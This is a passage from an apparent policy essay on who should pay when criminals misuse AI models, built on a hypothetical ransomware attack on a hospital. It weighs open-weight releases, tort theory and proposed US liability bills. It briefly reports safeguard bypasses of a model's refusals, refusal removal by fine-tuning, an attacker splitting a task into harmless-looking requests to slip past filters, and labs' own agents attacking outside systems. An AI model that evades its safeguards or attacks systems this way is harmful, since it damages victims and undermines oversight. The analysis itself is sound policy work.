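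The removal also doesn't seem to have made K3.1 Pro bad at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A court could take that as some evidence that the precaution was practical, although Moonshot would need to publish a score without the removal to show how much, if at all, the removal lowered performance.

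Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving selected security partners early access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026) and delaying publication of the weights while it finished its safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but anyone with the weights can repeat such tests. Early access may still have helped defenders find some flaws before attackers did.

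### Whether to exempt open releases

Open weights let researchers inspect a model and repeat experiments without worrying that the developer has changed or withdrawn it. They also let customers keep their data private, and smaller firms can compete with the largest laboratories by building on a model they could never afford to train. Publishers earn little from these uses, so full liability would probably lead them to publish too little.

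Liability in one country could also move honest users to foreign models without stopping many attackers. Cursor and the delivery company DoorDash already use Chinese models. If Amazon withdrew Ergo to avoid lawsuits, American businesses and criminals could both switch to K3.1 Pro, which is stronger. The hospital would be no safer and would lose one of the few publishers it could sue successfully.

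Lambert, who has long defended open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and Lambert saw little public evidence of a great change. After serious software flaws emerged later that month, Lambert largely stood by this view, but nervously, and admitted that "fine" might be the wrong word for the turbulence ahead. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the worst predictions, but much weaker evidence that open models aren't adding to the number of ordinary attacks, which could rise considerably without anyone being able to trace the cause.

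The strongest reason against a general exemption is that a release can't be undone and the people it harms had no say in it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice already leave significant gaps for these models. An exemption could also encourage developers to give up control of their models, because publishing a model's weights would carry less legal risk than hosting it.

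It may make more sense to exempt a release because it adds little to what people can already download than because it is open. Moonshot has a similar principle that its open releases shouldn't advance the most dangerous abilities available anywhere, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A better comparison is with the best open-weight model already available, because developers of closed models can refuse requests and ban users. K3.1 Pro would pass that comparison based on Moonshot's test, in which DeepSeek's model scored higher, though an independent tester should check the figures.

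GLM-5.3 would probably have failed such a test when Z.ai released it. The US government's AI testing centre described it in September as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, so an attacker who wanted that ability without an account had no equal substitute. Causation would therefore be easier to prove, and the threat of liability might have prevented more harm. But Z.ai, like Moonshot, is based in Beijing, so an American or European hospital might still win a judgment and be unable to collect it.

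## Is it fair to charge a developer for someone else's crime?

Fining the parents of fugitive hackers might reduce hacking, but most people would object even if it worked, because the parents did nothing wrong. A developer can make the same complaint about paying for the hospital's $3 million loss. The economic case for liability doesn't resolve that complaint, since a rule can prevent harm at low cost and still be unfair to someone.

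### Blame, compensation and prevention

When people call a developer responsible for an attack, they may be blaming it for acting badly and perhaps saying it deserves a penalty. They may instead mean that it owes the hospital money, or that it had a duty to prevent the attack.

Someone can owe a victim something without being to blame. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Honoré (1998) gives the example of a person who unavoidably trips somebody. They did nothing wrong but should still apologise, help the other person up and, if necessary, take them for treatment. An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts damages, which third parties such as insurers can pay for a defendant, with prison sentences, which nobody can serve for someone else. A law can therefore make a developer pay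 without punishing it, though lawmakers still need a reason for choosing the developer.

Blame is the hardest of these to justify. In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) distinguishes AI systems that people design or use to cause harm from lawful systems that cause harm unintentionally. Someone who builds a service for making nonconsensual sexual images might be an accomplice to its users' crimes. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a different position. Panattoni warns against expanding criminal law just to reassure people who feel insecure.

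*Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) proposes strict liability outside the criminal law for breaches of technical, ethical and safety standards, because prosecutors often can't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This seems fair if the money goes to victims. A large fine is harder to defend because it comes close to punishing a company without the protections of a criminal trial.

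### The attacker's free choice

The most natural objection to charging the developer has three premises:

1. People should answer only for their own wrongs.
2. The attacker freely chose to attack the hospital.
3. A free choice to do harm makes that harm the chooser's alone.

If all three premises are true, the developer owes nothing. Hardly anyone would dispute the one about the attacker's choice, so the argument depends on the other two.

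Suppose a locksmith teaches a burglar to open a particular neighbour's door, knowing why the burglar wants to learn. Both chose freely, and one person's guilt doesn't remove the other's, so the third premise is false. If the locksmith instead teaches an evening class of thirty people, one of whom turns out to be a burglar, the locksmith has done nothing wrong. The first premise holds in both cases, because the locksmith answers for knowingly helping, not for the burglary itself.

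A seller who ignores warnings is harder to judge. Suppose a neighbour phones a shop to warn that a man is coming to buy a crowbar to break into her house, and the shop sells it to him anyway. The shop doesn't want the burglary, but it committed a wrong of its own by ignoring the call. American courts are often more lenient. According to *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009), a garden shop may sell a hedge trimmer to a customer it knows to be irresponsible. Lending a car to an unfit driver can make the lender liable, but most states that have considered the question don't extend this to selling or giving one away. Vermont's highest court, by contrast, let an injured passenger sue a woman who had given her grandnephew money for a car, knowing that he abused drugs or alcohol and had no licence.

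Someone who lends a car keeps control of it, unlike someone who sells it. A developer that runs its own service resembles the lender, because every request runs on its computers, while a publisher of open weights resembles the seller. Morally, though, selling a car to someone who is obviously drunk is about as reckless as lending it. Control matters more later, when only the lender can demand the car back. So a publisher can be to blame for a careless release, but not for failing to stop an attack months afterwards.

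The objection is strongest for a toolmaker with millions of honest buyers. A fertiliser company knows that someone may turn its product into a bomb. Nevertheless, in 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by the owner of buildings damaged in a terrorist bombing. Such general knowledge is a poor basis for blame or liability, since otherwise the makers of cars and kitchen knives would have to answer for crimes too. But if a 50-cent additive would have stopped the fertiliser from exploding and the company left it out, the victims could complain about the company's own design decision.

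Courts take the culprit's freedom to choose seriously even when the harm is easy to foresee. Goldberg and Zipursky describe a New Year's party in Canada whose hosts knew one guest tended to drink too much. The guest drove away with probably three times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood, killed one person and severely injured three others. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed the victims no duty, because a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door".

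Goldberg and Zipursky argue that courts seldom hold people liable merely for making someone else's wrong more likely. When they do, the defendant usually either knowingly took part, as the locksmith did, or was careless in a way that would have been dangerous even if everyone else had behaved well. A train driver who doesn't sound the horn at a crossing endangers careful motorists as well as careless ones. A developer would be careless in this way if its agent were so reckless that it damaged strangers' computers even while doing honest work. The hospital can't use this argument, because it is complaining about a danger that only a criminal could create.

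Courts also recognise special duties to protect certain people or to control dangerous ones. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a psychotherapist must take steps, such as giving a warning, to protect a person whom a patient plans to attack. A developer's employee who reads a plan to attack a named hospital seems to be in much the same position, but a developer with millions of unread conversations on its servers does not.

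These rules describe how courts behave and shouldn't be treated as a record of what people generally think is fair. Goldberg and Zipursky expressly leave wider moral duties aside. The law is also less settled than their account may suggest. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) finds that American rules for cases where one wrong follows another are inconsistent. Goldberg and Zipursky themselves report that states disagree on whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car is liable for a thief's accident, with about twice as many rejecting such claims as allowing them.

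### Whether a failed investigation should matter

Another objection concerns the police:

1. What a developer owes should depend on what the developer did.
2. Whether the police find the attacker depends on the police, the attacker and luck.
3. So what a developer owes should not depend on whether the police find the attacker.

Imagine that developers A and B take the same precautions, and an attacker gets past both. The police catch A's attacker with $3 million in the bank but never identify B's. Under a rule of residual liability without fault, A pays nothing and B pays $3 million. B can reasonably ask what it did to deserve that. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* describes the same pattern with internet providers, which claimants and police increasingly pursued because they were frustrated by users' anonymity. That frustration doesn't justify the claims. Voyiakis, a legal scholar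 at the London School of Economics, takes it as beyond dispute that institutions may make people repair harm only if the harm is appropriately connected to their own agency.

One reply is that liability already depends on luck. In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, Keating describes two equally careless people: Fate, who injures someone and owes a ruinous sum, and Fortune, who injures nobody and owes nothing. He also cites a 1970 government study of "good" drivers in Washington, who had gone five years without an accident but made, on average, at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

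This reply answers the objection only if the developer was careless. Luck decided whether Fate or Fortune had to pay, but both had been careless. If B was careless, it already owes the hospital compensation, and a payment from the attacker would only reduce that debt. A is lucky that its attacker had money, but that isn't unfair to B. If B was careful, it owes money only because the investigation failed, and the objection succeeds.

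The premise that the outcome depends on the police also has exceptions. If a developer sold anonymous accounts or deleted its logs to avoid awkward questions, it helped cause the failure to identify the perpetrator. The hospital could then point to the developer's own conduct, though it would still have to show that the records would probably have led to someone able to pay.

### A culprit without a name

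Some people feel that when a crime has no defendant, somebody else ought to answer for it. Andreas Matthias introduced a related philosophical idea, the "responsibility gap", in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn, because nobody may be able to predict or control their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

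| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Culpability | An automated car crashes, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that an AI system helped to make |
| Public accountability | A citizen can't find out why a government agency's software refused a benefit |
| Active responsibility | A manager sincerely believes that preventing a product's harms is somebody else's job |

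The person who attacked the hospital intended the harm, has no excuse and deserves as much blame as any other ransomware attacker, so the attack doesn't create a culpability gap in this sense. The attacker just hasn't been identified, and making the developer pay doesn't transfer the attacker's guilt to the developer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, also warn that people with nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat.

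Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller take a more relaxed view. When a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think society can treat AI similarly if developers reduce the overall risk and keep each person's risk as low as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer, because people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. That criticism is fair, but it shows only that society needs better standards of care, not that someone must be guilty whenever a hospital loses its records.

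### Two innocent parties

The hospital can reply that someone must bear the loss, and that it is at least as innocent as the developer. The hospital is that innocent if it kept its software up to date, and the patients certainly are. Leaving the loss with the victim therefore needs a defence too.

But innocence isn't a reason to choose the developer either. A dentist in the next town is equally innocent, and nobody would charge the dentist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, the costs of a misfortune could fall on the victims, the whole community, those responsible, or someone else. If the developer was careful, the hospital's reply is a better argument for making the whole community pay. Divided among 150 million taxpayers, $3 million is two cents each. To justify charging the developer instead, the hospital needs a further reason, such as the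 developer's profit or its ability to prevent the attack.

The public may also have a special obligation to victims. Civil recourse theory, which Goldberg and Zipursky helped to develop, holds that the state forbids people to take revenge and so owes them a legal way to confront whoever wronged them. The hospital has given up revenge, but it can't use its right to sue because nobody can find the perpetrator. One could argue that the state should make up for this, especially if it spent very little on the search. Goldberg and Zipursky's principle doesn't go that far, because it requires the state only to let victims seek a remedy, not to ensure that they get one. It gives the hospital even less help against a careful developer, because the right applies only against the wrongdoer.

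### What honest users pay

A developer will pass at least some of its costs on to its customers. Most customers have never attacked anyone, so they can object that they are paying for a crime they didn't commit.

This objection is weak as far as prices go. If a service has 10 million subscribers, the hospital's loss costs each of them 30 cents. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point about railways and factories in 1897. "The public really pays the damages," he wrote, so the question was how far the public should insure the safety of those whose work it uses. Subscribers benefit from the service and the hospital may not, so if the price leaves out the harm that the service helps to cause, hospitals are in effect subsidising the subscribers.

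Refusals and surveillance are more serious because developers can't spread them evenly across users. A security tester may lose a month's income if the developer closes their account, and someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may not want an employee to read the conversation. A 30-cent refund wouldn't make up for either. The sex workers who lost their advertising sites after FOSTA were in a similar position.

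These burdens come from efforts to prevent attacks, not from compensation itself. A flat charge that every developer paid regardless of its precautions would raise prices without giving anyone a reason to read more conversations or build better filters. Lawmakers who want liability to change developers' behaviour have to accept some responsibility for how that change affects honest users.

### The richest defendant

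Developers also worry that courts would make whoever has the most money pay. Suppose a jury awards $3 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 35% to a bankrupt computer-rental firm and 5% to a large developer. The developer's share is $150,000, but under joint and several liability it pays the whole $3 million because it is the only one with any money.

The developer is right to find this unfair, at least if its carelessness was minor. But its complaint is about the amount, and it still owes its own share of $150,000. A court could limit each company to its own share, but that would leave the hospital $2.85 million short. A company's wealth can be a reason to charge it for the loss, because it can bear the loss more easily, but a government can spread the loss more widely than any company.

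A related complaint is that third parties are convenient substitutes for the real offenders. In *Beware of the Watchdog*, Alzola (2017) questions the case for targeting auditors, lawyers and securities analysts instead of the people who commit corporate fraud. Alzola argues that such liability may be unfair and may have bad effects, including on which clients auditors accept and what the public expects of an audit. Both problems could arise with AI. Developers might drop small security firms as customers, and hospitals might rely on other people's filters instead of repairing their own computers.

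The comparison with auditors is less helpful on fairness. An auditor is paid to examine a particular client's accounts, so blaming an auditor who didn't look seems more reasonable than blaming a developer that never promised to examine anyone. On the other hand, the executives who commit a fraud can usually be identified. When nobody can find the attacker, a court that holds the developer liable isn't letting a known offender go. A government that cuts its cybercrime police and then sues developers would be much closer to what Alzola criticises.

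### Taking the rough with the smooth

Anyone who argues for charging developers has to answer these objections and also explain why the developer should pay rather than the dentist.

Honoré offers one explanation, which he calls taking the rough with the smooth. People who control a situation from which they may gain or lose can keep the gains, but must accept the risk of the losses. Honoré regards this as a kind of distributive justice, meaning fairness in how society shares benefits and burdens. The idea helps explain why employers pay for accidents their employees cause at work.

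The principle requires control as well as benefit. A developer running its own service has both, though its control is incomplete and the attacker, unlike an employee, isn't working for it. A volunteer who publishes open weights may have neither. A company that publishes them to attract customers benefits but gives up most of its control on release.

Benefiting from AI is not enough to justify charging the developer in particular. The cloud company, the chipmaker and the developer's honest customers all gain from AI, and so does the hospital if it uses a model to write its letters. If everyone who benefits should contribute, much of the cost would fall on the public.

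Honoré's wider theory, outcome responsibility, holds that people are responsible for what their actions bring about, including results they didn't intend. This doesn't necessarily make the developer responsible for the attack, because Honoré says that later interventions limit how far an action's consequences extend, and that people often stop looking for causes once they reach a voluntary act. He allows for exceptions, since the choice of cause depends on the purpose of the inquiry. For example, a safety investigator should ask why the account stayed open, even if a prosecutor can stop at the attacker.

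A person who is responsible for an outcome does not necessarily have to pay for it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* treats whether they must pay as a separate moral question, which different theories answer differently. Honoré says that a person who caused harm without fault has a duty to try to put it right, but that acknowledging the harm and apologising may be enough.

### Unusual risks

Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so the risks roughly cancel out. A tiger's keeper imposes a risk on the neighbours that they don't impose in return. If the tiger escapes, it seems fair for the keeper to pay, however strong the cage was. This argument justifies compensation without blame, so the attacker's guilt doesn't refute it. It can also cover dangers that depend on a criminal, such as a store of explosives that a thief might break into.

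Whether releasing a model is more like keeping a tiger or driving a car depends on what other models are available. GLM-5.3 had no equal among downloadable models in September 2026, so releasing it arguably created an unusual risk. Releasing the tenth model of similar ability adds much less risk. The argument for charging developers therefore applies mainly to those at the frontier, and for a limited time. It also weakens as more hospitals use AI and impose some of the same risks on others.

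Jules Coleman's theory of corrective justice requires people to repair the effects of their wrongful acts, and a loss can be wrongful in the relevant sense without anyone being morally to blame. But the theory is of limited use here because, as the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, it leaves open which acts are wrongful and when a person is responsible for the result. The developer and the hospital could both accept it and still disagree about whether releasing the model was wrongful. *Corrective Justice, Well-being, and Responsibility* adds that Coleman explains strict liability for risky activities as a form of fault, so he can't account for every case of strict liability. Anyone who wants a careful developer to pay will need the tiger argument or something like it.

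### Cheap precautions

Most people think that someone who can easily prevent serious harm ought to do so. If the developer's staff see an agent encrypting a hospital's records and can stop it by closing one account, they should close it. The attacker's free choice doesn't excuse the staff from acting, because precautions exist to protect people from those who may choose to harm them. The duty applies whether or not the police later find the attacker, since it arose before they opened the case.

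American and English law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib explains this by saying that no transaction connects the bystander to the victim. A developer that runs its own service isn't quite a bystander, because its computers generate the commands that do the damage. The publisher of an open-weight model is closer to a bystander during the attack, so its duty applies earlier, when it decides how to train and release the model.

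A precaution should count as "cheap" only if it also puts little burden on honest users. Closing an account after a clear warning passes that test, while reading every customer's conversations probably fails it. The argument also applies to the hospital, which may have been able to fix its software in an afternoon. Several parties can have a duty to prevent the same attack, and one party's failure doesn't excuse the others.

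A developer may not recognise its duty, or may recognise it and not act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat both as gaps in active responsibility. They also criticise "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules can solve the problem without changes in how people work. A company could pay every judgment against it while its engineers still thought of misuse as the legal department's problem.

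Developers will make mistakes even if they take the duty seriously. Thompson (2015), in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, proposes judging internet intermediaries by their reasoning rather than by the outcome of their decisions. On that approach, a developer would not be to blame if it investigated a warning properly but wrongly left the account open. It would be to blame if it never read the warning, even if the attack then failed.

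### What a careful developer owes

The objections have different force against blame, compensation and prevention.

| Objection | Against blame | Against a duty to compensate | Against a duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker chose to attack | Succeeds unless the developer also did wrong | Succeeds unless the developer did wrong or created an unusual risk | Fails |
| The police's failure isn't the developer's doing | Succeeds | Succeeds if that failure is the only reason for payment | Fails |
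| Honest users bear the cost | Beside the point | Weak if the cost is a small price rise | Strong against refusals and surveillance |
| Courts will choose the richest defendant | Succeeds if wealth is the only reason | Limits the amount | Beside the point |

None of the objections protects a developer that ignored a clear warning. It was to blame, it failed in its duty to prevent the attack, and it owes compensation for any harm its failure caused.

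The question is hardest when the developer was careful. Suppose the attacker used a convincing false identity and split the work into harmless-looking requests that no reasonable filter would have caught. The developer isn't to blame, but it is more closely connected to the attack than the dentist is. Honoré's example of the accidental trip suggests the developer should help. It could preserve its logs, give the police what the law allows, warn other hospitals and tell the victim what the agent did. A publisher of open weights has no logs, but it could help investigators recognise its model on a seized computer.

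Whether this developer also owes money depends mainly on the risk it created. If its model was far more dangerous than any other available, it seems fair for the developer to pay part of the $3 million even though it took care. If the attacker could have chosen from several equally capable models, the loss looks more like a general cost of a technology that most of society uses, and the case for the public paying is stronger.

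## Liability rules proposed for AI misuse

Under current American law, the hospital will probably recover little of its $3 million unless the developer or host ignored a clear warning. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told the US Senate that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. Lawmakers and campaigners have since proposed rules that would make developers pay more often, and other proposals would make developers harder to sue.

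### Six ways to allocate the loss

| Rule | What triggers payment | Who pays | Main defence | Who bears the loss if the defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the loss | The careless firm | It took reasonable care | The hospital |
| Strict liability | The model caused the loss | The developer | Its model wasn't the cause | The hospital |
| Residual liability | Nobody can identify the attacker or make them pay | The developer or host | The attacker is within reach | The attacker, or the hospital if the attacker has no money |
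| Safe harbour | A firm fails to meet a published standard and is liable under ordinary law | The firm that fell short | It met the standard | The hospital |
| Compulsory insurance | The insured firm is liable under one of the other rules | The insurer, up to a limit | The firm isn't liable, or the policy excludes the loss | The hospital, or the firm if only the policy fails |
| Compensation fund | The victim proves an eligible attack and loss | AI companies through a levy, or taxpayers | The claim doesn't qualify | The hospital |

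Suppose the police never find the attacker, but the hospital can prove whose model the attacker used.

| Rule | Paid-service version | Open-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $3 million if the developer ignored a clear warning and closing the account would have stopped the attack | Probably nothing, unless the release itself was careless |
| Strict liability | $3 million, even if the developer was careful | $3 million, if the publisher has the money and a court can reach it |
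| Residual liability | $3 million | $3 million in theory, because the publisher can almost never name the attacker |
| Safe harbour | Nothing if the developer met the standard | Nothing if the publisher met the standard before release |
| Compulsory insurance | The same award as under the liability rule, but easier to collect | The same, if any insurer will cover the release |
| Compensation fund | Up to the fund's limit | Up to the fund's limit |

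Under strict liability, the hospital would avoid a long argument about industry practice but would still have to argue causation. The developer could claim that the attacker would have succeeded with a different model. A fund avoids that dispute because it doesn't have to decide whether the attack depended on a particular model.

A safe harbour tells companies in advance what they have to do. Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches, in place since 2018, gives businesses a defence to some claims if their security programme follows a recognised framework. However, the standard may fall behind the attackers. Suppose it gives developers 24 hours to review a serious alert. A developer that reviews the hospital's alert after 20 hours owes nothing, although the agent finished in 90 minutes. Under negligence, a court could decide that 20 hours was too slow.

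### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment easier to collect but doesn't make anyone liable. If the law requires negligence and the developer was careful, its insurer owes the hospital nothing. The policy limit also caps what the insurer pays. If one model helped attackers cause $3 million in losses at each of 100 hospitals, and its developer had a $100 million policy and no other assets, each hospital would receive only $1 million.

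Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. Weil explains in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a developer unable to buy a policy or raise enough capital from investors could not deploy its system. Insurers would in effect decide which models reached the market. That seems workable for a hosted service, because its insurer can check how quickly the company responds to alerts and raise the premium if it is slow. An insurer of open weights can't reduce the risk after release, so it might charge more than a small publisher could afford.

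In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by hit-and-run and uninsured drivers. Every motor insurer must contribute to it, so insured drivers fund it through their premiums. A similar fund for cyberattacks could compensate a hospital that was attacked, then take over its claim against the attacker. The fund could recover money if the police later found the attacker and the attacker was able to pay.

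If such a fund paid 500 claims a year averaging $2 million, it would need $1 billion a year. A 0.5% levy would raise that if AI companies had combined revenue of $200 billion. Publishers that give their models away would contribute nothing, though the government could put part of the levy on rented AI chips. A flat levy also gives companies no reason to prevent attacks. Charging more to companies whose models are found to have been used in attacks would give them a reason, but it would penalise those that look for misuse and report it.

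A fund for AI-enabled attacks alone is also hard to justify. A hospital that lost $3 million to a human hacker needs the money just as much, and many victims couldn't prove which kind of attack they had suffered. A fund for all serious cyberattacks would be simpler and fairer to victims, but AI companies could reasonably object to financing all of it.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears most of the risk above the limit. Weil opposes this model for AI because developers would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters. Weil adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems. This objection is weaker for losses the size of the hospital's, which would fall well below any sensible limit.

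### Bills before Congress

Several of the 2026 bills followed incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents attacked outside systems, including an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Rules written for agents that go wrong on their own may not cover an agent that follows a criminal's instructions.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would cover some deliberate misuse. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for careless design. Developers would also be strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Ransomware is a foreseeable misuse of a model that can hack, so the attacker's intent would not automatically defeat a claim against the developer.

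The claimant would usually have to propose a reasonable alternative design. "Manifestly unreasonable" designs are an exception, but the bill doesn't define that term, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the hospital's main obstacles. But only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals could sue. As an institution, the hospital might have no claim of its own, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. An injured patient could sue. So could the women in the Grok images, because the bill also covers emotional distress and damage to reputation.

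If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would let courts make the deployer pay instead. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for other people. A host that ran Kimi K3.1 Pro for the attacker could therefore owe whatever the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot, would have owed. This resembles residual liability, except that the host takes on the developer's liability rather than the attacker's. The rule would do little in the open-weight version, because a firm that only rents out a computer probably isn't operating the model, which would leave the attacker as the only deployer.

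Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October 2026. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators promote AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks") (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. An agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage. Its developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack but did not adopt reasonable safeguards.

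Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had spoken at a hearing on 30 September of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way". A test based on what a developer should have known is closer to negligence, which would be easier to prove than recklessness. The test doesn't seem to depend on who gave the agent its instructions, so the bill probably covers a stranger's deliberate attack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* also describes the senators' aim as liability for the misuse of AI systems.

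Using the hacking law would also help the hospital because it already lets victims recover the cost of responding to an attack and the income they lose while their systems are down, which make up most of the hospital's loss. But the law bars civil claims for negligently designed software, so the amendment would have to override that bar. A publisher of open weights could also argue that it released only a model and that the attacker built the agent.

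The bill would create both criminal and civil liability, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Imprisoning executives for something they should have known but did not is much harder to defend than awarding damages.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. That would help a hospital harmed by an agent doing a legitimate task. It is less clear whether the draft covers an agent that follows a criminal's instructions, which would determine whether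 it helps in either version of the hospital case.

Other senators have discussed a duty of care enforced by the commerce secretary, who could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Such a duty might prevent attacks, but it would not by itself compensate the hospital. If the override extended to state liability rules, the hospital could lose a claim it has now.

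Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written two bills for state legislatures to adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It covers only catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

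The ARCH Act has no exception for a criminal's deliberate act, so it appears to cover misuse. The hospital's loss is too small to reach the financial threshold. Even 334 hospitals with the same loss might not reach it, because most of their combined $1.002 billion would be lost income and technicians' fees rather than property damage. The hospital's best argument would be that it is critical infrastructure, which might work for the only major trauma centre in a small state but probably not for one of twenty hospitals in a city.

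The bill would make publishers of open weights liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm during the five years after release, including harm from altered versions of their models. A model unmatched in its first month may be much weaker than dozens of free alternatives by its fifth year, and so add little to the danger. The developer could dispute causation, but the bill has no rule that reduces liability as alternatives appear.

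The ARCH Act exempts cloud companies, hosts and other businesses that use or supply the model, as long as they are independent of the developer. The exemption applies only to claims under the Act, so the hospital could still sue a host for negligence. But when only the host could see the misuse, the Act seems to put strict liability on the wrong party, because a careful developer would have to pay even if the host had ignored a warning.

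The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would cover more hosts and more kinds of harm. It would make advanced models products under state law and direct courts to consider whether a developer had adopted safeguards against foreseeable misuse, including attempts to remove a model's refusals by further training. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, unless the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. Removing refusals is among the best-known modifications of open-weight models, so their publishers could rarely use this defence when that alteration caused the harm.

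The product bill would also make everyone in the model's "value chain" jointly and severally liable for a defective model if their conduct was a close enough cause of the harm. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses the model, so the attacker is in the chain. The hospital could collect the full $3 million from the developer, which could then ask a court to make the attacker contribute. If the attacker cannot be identified, the developer would have to pay the attacker's share too. But the hospital would first have to prove a defect, and the bill would leave in place state limits on claims for purely financial loss.

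### Proposals to narrow liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in 2025 to protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. According to PYMNTS, developers would qualify only if they published a model card (a document describing the model) and the model's main design specifications. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect developers that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

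The RISE Act would not apply to the attack on the hospital, because the attacker wasn't practising a profession. Its reasoning also fits misuse poorly. A doctor who reads the model card can decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and the patient can sue the doctor. The hospital could not reject the attacker's choice of model and has nobody to sue except the developer.

An Illinois bill would give frontier developers a broader safe harbour, protecting them from liability for certain very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The ARCH Act would do almost the reverse, making developers strictly liable for harms of that size. Publishing a safety report doesn't prove that the developer acted on it, though the report may give researchers useful information.

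| Proposal | Basis of liability | Does it cover a stranger's deliberate misuse? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, and strict liability for defects | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable and the claimant proves carelessness or a defect | Before the Senate, not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Failure to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking | Probably | Before the Senate, not passed |
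| CLAIM Act | Strict liability for harm by developers' agents | Unclear | Discussion draft |
| ARCH Act | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Apparently | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Defective product | Yes, if the claimant proves a defect | Model bill for states |
| RISE Act | Safe harbour for professional use | No | Before the Senate, not passed |

Federal bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. Democrats, who will control both chambers, are preparing legislation on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto it.

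### Liability instead of regulation

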